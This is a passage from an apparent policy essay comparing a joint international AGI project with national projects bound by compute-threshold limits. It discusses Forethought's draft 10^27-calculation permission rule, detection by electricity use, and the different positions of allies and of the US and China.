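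These measures work better together, since an inspector's warning is more useful to partners who have sites and encrypted copies of their own. Even then, they mostly limit the other members' losses, and none can stop a host that already has the running model and values a few months' lead more than its partners' goodwill.

### Limits on separate national projects

Rival states could avoid many of these problems by not building together. Each would keep its own data centres and model weights, and they would agree only on limits, such as not training a model above a certain size without inspection. If the agreement collapsed, neither side could seize the other's chips or take a shared model.

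Under Forethought's draft, members would need permission to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that limit in about nine and a half months, and a million chips would reach it in about a month. A site of either size would use so much electricity that a rival would have some chance of noticing it, even without inspectors inside.

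Supporters of a joint project can reply that a limit leaves the rivalry in place. Each side would keep its best researchers working just below the limit, and better methods would gradually let them build more dangerous models without exceeding it. Cheating could also be harder to detect in a rival's national laboratory than in a shared one where foreign engineers work every day. Members of a joint project would share its profits, whereas a limit mostly requires states to give something up.

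The reply is strongest for allies, who can put engineers in one another's laboratories without much fear of espionage. The United States and China would see the presence of those engineers as a reason to refuse a joint project, and if a limit failed, both would at least keep what they had before. A joint project that excludes a major rival also needs a limit, so the choice between the two is less stark than it seems. Forethought wants its project to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, which is impossible if China keeps training large models outside it.
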